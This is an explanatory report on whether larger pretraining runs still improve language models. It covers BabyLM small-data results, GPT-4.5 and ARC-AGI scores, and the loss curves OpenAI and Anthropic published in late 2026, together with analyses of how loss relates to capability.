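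BabyDeBERTa-zh led on language understanding with only 14 million parameters. Training it on passages of up to 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, before using the full-length text raised its score from 59.7 to 61.0. Curriculum learning can therefore help, though the gain was small. Training recipes don't always carry over from one contest to another. BabyDragon got worse when its team added next-token prediction in the style of GPT-BERT.

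The main BabyLM Challenge added a multilingual track in 2026. Entrants divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese as they like, which tests whether learning one language helps with a similar or a distant one. Because languages need different numbers of bytes to express the same content, the rules treat 105 MB of Dutch as equal to 100 MB of English. The text comes from a collection that Jumelet and colleagues assembled for 45 languages. Only 9 of the languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, and 21 have about 1 million.

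### Grammar without much knowledge

Models learn much of their grammar from very little text. GPT-BERT's BLiMP score rose only from 81.2 to 86.1 with ten times as many words, which agrees with the 2020 finding that RoBERTa learned most grammar early. But BLiMP covers common constructions, and Bazin and colleagues point to a harder test of constructions that linguists cite as too rare in children's input to learn by imitation. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on it, compared with 50% for guessing. On forming questions, such models stayed close to chance even with 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results neither refute nor prove Chomsky's argument.

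The models lag much further behind on world knowledge. Most 2024 entries scored close to 50% on EWoK, and GPT-BERT's 58.4% was the highest. Some entrants had first reported 60% to 70%, probably because the scoring program always chose the same answer when a model gave two sentences equal probability. Once the organizers broke ties at random, most of those scores fell to between 50% and 60%. The corpus may not contain the facts that EWoK tests, or networks may learn patterns of language more readily than relations between things.

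Few-shot learning hardly appears at this scale. In 2023 and 2024, the organizers put examples in their baselines' prompts, but accuracy was often no better than chance, so they used fine-tuning instead. Gul and colleagues still list in-context learning as an open problem for models of this size. This is unsurprising, because in the HyperCLOVA experiments few-shot scores dropped sharply when the corpus shrank to 6 billion tokens, which is still about 50 times the BabyLM limit.

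Researchers hoped in 2020 that better methods would teach a model sooner which features matter. Mueller and Linzen's result is the best evidence that this can happen, since 5 million words of simple speech produced a preference that took 1 billion words of Wikipedia. ELC-BERT's preference for linguistic rules after training on 100 million words also supports this, but its 10-million-word version and most other 2023 entries still favored surface rules. The organizers dropped MSGS from the main tests in 2024, so later winners' higher scores show better grammar but not whether the models rely on it when a surface rule would also work. The contests' word limits also keep them from testing whether a winning method would still reduce the amount of text needed by a developer with billions of words to train on.

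## 2024 to 2026: whether larger pretraining runs still pay

While the BabyLM entrants studied how well they could use a small amount of text, the leading laboratories had far more text and compute than anyone before them. By late 2024, many researchers doubted that using more of either for pretraining was still worth the cost. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures in which the loss of its base models had begun to fall quickly again, and Anthropic published its own figures two weeks later.

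### The argument from a fixed supply of text

The best-known doubt about larger pretraining runs came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He argued that compute keeps growing as chips, algorithms and data centers improve, but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel. He expected later progress to come from AI agents, synthetic data and more computation at the time of answering. A month earlier, he had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had leveled off.

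A laboratory could run out of new text while more would still improve its models, or it could have plenty left and find that the next tenfold increase in compute improved them too little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about thirty times the size of the largest training datasets of the time, so supply was probably not yet the limit. The immediate dispute was over how much larger runs still improved results.

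### GPT-4.5 and the price of a larger run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model at the time. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, explained that each 0.5 increase in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Unlike OpenAI's o-series, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, which is trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It is therefore a fairly clean example of scaling up pretraining, although OpenAI also post-trained it to follow instructions.

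The table gives OpenAI's own launch scores, in percent, for GPT-4.5, for the smaller GPT-4o, and for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

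GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by 24 points on factual questions. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger T5 models recalled more facts when extra labeled examples did not help. But a small reasoning model beat GPT-4.5 on science, mathematics and software, and OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 input as for GPT-4o input.

GPT-4.5 had a lukewarm reception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 57% of everyday questions, but when Karpathy posted five pairs of answers for a public vote, GPT-4o's won in four. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

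Trevor Chow tested whether GPT-4.5, despite the disappointment over it, had broken the trend set by earlier models. Chow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models as the trend and found that GPT-4.5 lay on it, so the larger run had improved the model about as much as earlier models would have led one to expect. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so anyone who places it on a compute trend has to estimate that figure. Meta also trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens each, so they differ mainly in size, and GPT-4.5's place on the trend is weak evidence about the value of more text.

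Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, argued that returns had fallen. Part of his case is that they were always poor. Under the 2020 formula, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Laboratories could afford such returns when a tenfold increase might cost a few million dollars. When the next tenfold increase costs billions, they have reason to spend the money elsewhere, even if the curve hasn't changed. Chow and Ord can both be right, since a model can match the trend exactly even when further scaling is no longer worth the price.

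OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, fits Ord's reading. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, but Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute, because OpenAI could improve a smaller model with extra post-training faster than it could pretrain another very large one. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again. *Introducing GPT‑5* also reports that the reasoning version outperformed o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, while writing 50–80% fewer tokens. It gives neither the size of the corpus nor the compute used in pretraining.

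### ARC-AGI as a test of learning from examples

Most benchmarks test knowledge and the ability to learn from examples together, so a higher score can come from either. GPT-4.5's clearest gain, for example, was in facts. ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is meant to test learning without the knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape, or to continue a pattern until it hits a wall. The solver then gets a new first grid and must draw the second one exactly. Most rules appear in only one task, so the solver has to work out the rule almost entirely from the examples in the prompt.

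Pretraining alone raised ARC-AGI scores very slowly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5 reached about 10%. Chollet estimated that the scale of pretraining grew about 50,000-fold over the whole period.

| Model | Year | Reasoning model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 0 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | No | 5 | |
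| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | No | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 2025 | Yes | 53 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Yes | 65.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Yes | 75.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2025 | Yes | 90.5 | 54.2 |

(ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from March 2025. For GPT-5.2 Pro the two scores come from different reasoning settings.)

Scores jumped with reasoning models. A week after Sutskever's talk, OpenAI announced that an early version of o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times the computation. OpenAI had trained that version partly on the test's public practice tasks, and the version it released scored 53%. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o was the base for o1, o3 and o4-mini, so GPT-4o's 5% and the released o3's 53% come from essentially the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning with longer answers had added 48 points, compared with about 5 points from ten times the pretraining compute.

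This evidence against pretraining is inconclusive for two reasons. ARC-AGI counts only perfect grids, so it can hide steady progress, as exact-match scoring does in arithmetic. Better pretraining may have brought the models' grids closer to correct without making many more of them perfect. The higher scores may also reflect some familiarity with the test. The ARC Prize Foundation found that a Gemini 3 model used the test's standard number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC tasks had evidently become common in training data, so a high score in 2025 is weaker evidence of learning from three examples than it would have been in 2020.

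Scores kept rising afterwards. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026.

### Google's account of Gemini 3

Google made the clearest claim in this period that pretraining still improved models. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed the model's gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. Responding directly to Sutskever's view, he wrote that the pretraining gain from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight".

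Vinyals published no loss figures and did not explain whether the gain came from a larger model, more text, better text or a better design. A developer's claims about its own new product also call for some skepticism. Still, his statement gave outsiders a reason to suspect that the slowdown was specific to OpenAI, and the loss curves published a year later also suggest this.

### OpenAI's loss figures

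On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss. OpenAI measured every model on one fixed snapshot of held-out code from its own repository. The machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, summarizing a 2025 talk by the GPT-4.5 team, reported that OpenAI had already judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on internal code because large models had often been trained on public benchmark questions.

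The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the main loss values and the abilities Pachocki associated with them. The middle column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
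| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the basis of the o-series |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (projected) | About 50% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a passage. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 saves 0.23 per token, or 4.6 over a 20-token line of code, so the better model gives the exact line about a hundred times the probability (e^4.6). How much these gains matter also depends on the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows for this code. If it were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.20, the same improvement would have removed about a fifth.

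The list of abilities was compiled after the fact. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The projected row therefore contains a predicted number but no predicted abilities.

### A flat stretch and then a steep one

METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

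The earlier slope of 0.022 a year amounts to a total fall of 0.07 to 0.09 over three to four years. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08, so almost none of the fall came after GPT-4. Mowshowitz describes the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5, released more than a year after it. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

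In hindsight, GPT-4.5's larger run did reduce loss, and OpenAI's later models did not match it until 2026. OpenAI stopped selling the model because it was too expensive to serve, not because pretraining had stopped working. The chart also supports Ord's view of the same period, since for nearly three years OpenAI found better uses for its compute than lowering loss.

If GPT-5.2's base model predicted code about as well as GPT-4's, then lower loss contributed very little to the rise from near zero to 54% on ARC-AGI-2. Code is a narrow sample, though, and a base model can improve in ways that a test on one company's repository does not measure.

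### Delayed research, tokenizers and code

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers the simplest explanation for the steep part. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once, and outside analysts widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. The Decoder likewise reports Brockman calling GPT-5.5 the end of a two-year research effort. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then used the spare compute it had built up in several larger runs. The timing is plausible. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four. The writer, who goes only by gw, does not claim this is certainly what happened, but calls it "the null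 hypothesis to beat".

Forecasts depend on why progress sped up. If the cause was a one-time release of delayed research, the rate would fall back toward the earlier one once the backlog ran out, whereas a lasting change in how laboratories do research would sustain the faster rate. At the faster rate of 0.156 a year, a laboratory at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's projected range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate. 杨 reports Pachocki's warning that AI systems already contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and that a rush of basic advances could come as early as 2027. A few data points over nine months are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

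Part of OpenAI's plateau could be an artifact of a change in tokenizer. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary of the one used in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95, or 0.96, and would seem worse. Correcting for a difference of that size would equal two years of progress at the slow rate. The same effect does not explain the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one that splits text into more tokens.

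Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small, and Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely. Ord also objected that laboratories have been training on a larger share of code, which would lower the loss on code more than the loss on other text. If the loss on code followed the 2020 formula for distinct text, doubling the code in a corpus would cut a loss of 0.91 by about 0.06, which is how much the steep line falls in four or five months, without any improvement on novels or legal contracts. Raschka, who takes the chart as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, lists the amount of code in the mixture among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

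Ivanov has the best evidence against the objection that OpenAI's steep line is only about code. He measured open models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text newer than any of the models' training data. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his conclusions were nearly the same whichever kind he used. This is not conclusive, because he could not test OpenAI's models, and a company that concentrated heavily on code in 2026 might not resemble the open developers. OpenAI also used a fixed snapshot, so its later models may have been trained on more text that uses the same libraries and conventions. Ivanov's newer text avoids this problem.

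### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on December 4, 2026 with a chart showing that Anthropic's pretraining loss, like OpenAI's, falls over time. Techkoll reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their levels.

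Anthropic's pretraining loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's barely moved, and Google reported one of its largest pretraining gains in late 2025. If the supply of internet text had set the limit in 2023, it should have held back every lab, so OpenAI's plateau looks like a result of its own choices and difficulties. This is good evidence against the strong reading of Sutskever's talk, that pretraining was nearing its limit by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence against his point about text, because a company can lower its loss for years with larger models, better filtering and synthetic data while the stock of human writing stays the same.

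### Equal loss, unequal ability

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest case of capability rising without a drop in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that their pretraining losses were about the same, but that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The losses were similar because the two models share a base model. They were released less than a year apart, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

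Kaplan, of Anthropic, argues that loss does not reflect much of what makes a finished model capable. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability, on the ECI among other measures, with almost no change in loss. Pachocki concedes a similar point. 杨 notes as a caveat that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's performance without lowering its perplexity.

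Loss and capabilities began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. Loss began to fall faster in 2026, but according to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. If loss drove ability at a fixed rate, capabilities should not have accelerated in 2024, and the faster fall in loss should have shown up in the benchmarks by now.

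nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that runs on into late 2026, breaks the first acceleration down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own rate doubled in late 2025. Many observers put the later change down to AI agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, suspects that it was the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

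Researchers at METR proposed another reason for the missing break in a note of December 5, 2026. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, as well as in how well they predict text. Benchmarks such as the ECI don't limit how much a model writes, so better use of those tokens can raise scores with little change in loss. If OpenAI emphasized long reasoning until 2025 and pretraining in 2026, the combined gains could have grown at a steady pace throughout. METR offers this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports.

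The gains from reinforcement learning may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. Epoch AI examined four measures, and one of them, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. Pretraining gains might spread more evenly, as the fall in loss did across web pages, books and Wikipedia in the 2020 experiments, but none of these sources compares the two kinds of gain on the same new tasks.

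### Capability at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to put a number on the part that pretraining does not explain. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight-line formula:

ECI score = constant + *a* × loss of the base model + *b* × release date

He corrected the loss for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient *b* estimates how much a model's score rises per year when its base model gets no better at predicting text. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved over the same period, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

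By this estimate, a developer whose base models stayed at the same loss for two years would still have gained about 14 points, while the leading open models gained about 27. The other 13 points or so, about half the gain, coincided with falling loss. This is the best available estimate of how much pretraining still contributed when many considered it finished, and the contribution is large.

Ivanov states most of the regression's limits himself. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. It might also fail if a cap on loss forced laboratories to put all their effort into post-training, which the data do not cover. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. Fitting only one company's models changed the figure, but not by more than the margin of error. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the sample leaves out the first jump from ordinary models to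 reasoning ones. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points in under a year, over three times the rate he found at a fixed loss.

The 6.9 points cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because release date is a proxy for everything else that improved, including longer answers, better-tuned prompts and any quality of a base model that its loss does not capture. The two contributions also may not simply add, as a linear formula assumes, since reinforcement learning may work better on a stronger base. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation for the later stages, and The Decoder suggested that GPT-5.5 could be the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for the last one.

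Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a system that outperforms the best human AI researchers. If so, laboratories may keep pretraining larger models only because it is cheaper than relying on post-training alone.

They also explain why loss can be a misleading measure even of pretraining. A model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. More realistically, a lab might train a model partly to fill gaps in text or to predict several tokens at once, and its next-token loss might then look poor for how capable it is.

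### What the curves leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted loss against time. Neither chart shows how many tokens each model was trained on, how many of those were distinct, the model's size or its training compute. Ivanov gives the size range of his open models but not how much text they were trained on. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5 gives neither the model's size nor the amount of training text.

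The fall in loss therefore cannot be attributed to more text. According to the published Chinchilla formula, doubling Chinchilla's tokens would lower its loss by about 0.03, and so would making the model four times as large with no extra text. Better filtering or a better optimizer could also lower the loss, as could a larger share of code when the test is on code. Patel and Han's small experiments suggest that better data probably contributed, but they mostly tested the quality of the text rather than the amount.

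GPT-4.5 had a far better loss than GPT-4o and, according to Karpathy, about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Under the rule that compute is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, the increase could have come from a model ten times as large, ten times as many tokens, or some combination of the two. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, Altman said compute no longer limited the best models the company could produce, and the team said it next needed models to learn more from each piece of data. That suggests GPT-4.5 had already been trained on much of the text OpenAI thought worth using.

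Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show whether each unit of compute still improves performance as much as it used to, which is what Chow and Ord disagreed about. Finding out whether the extra compute went into training on more text would also require the size of each model and the number of distinct tokens in its corpus.
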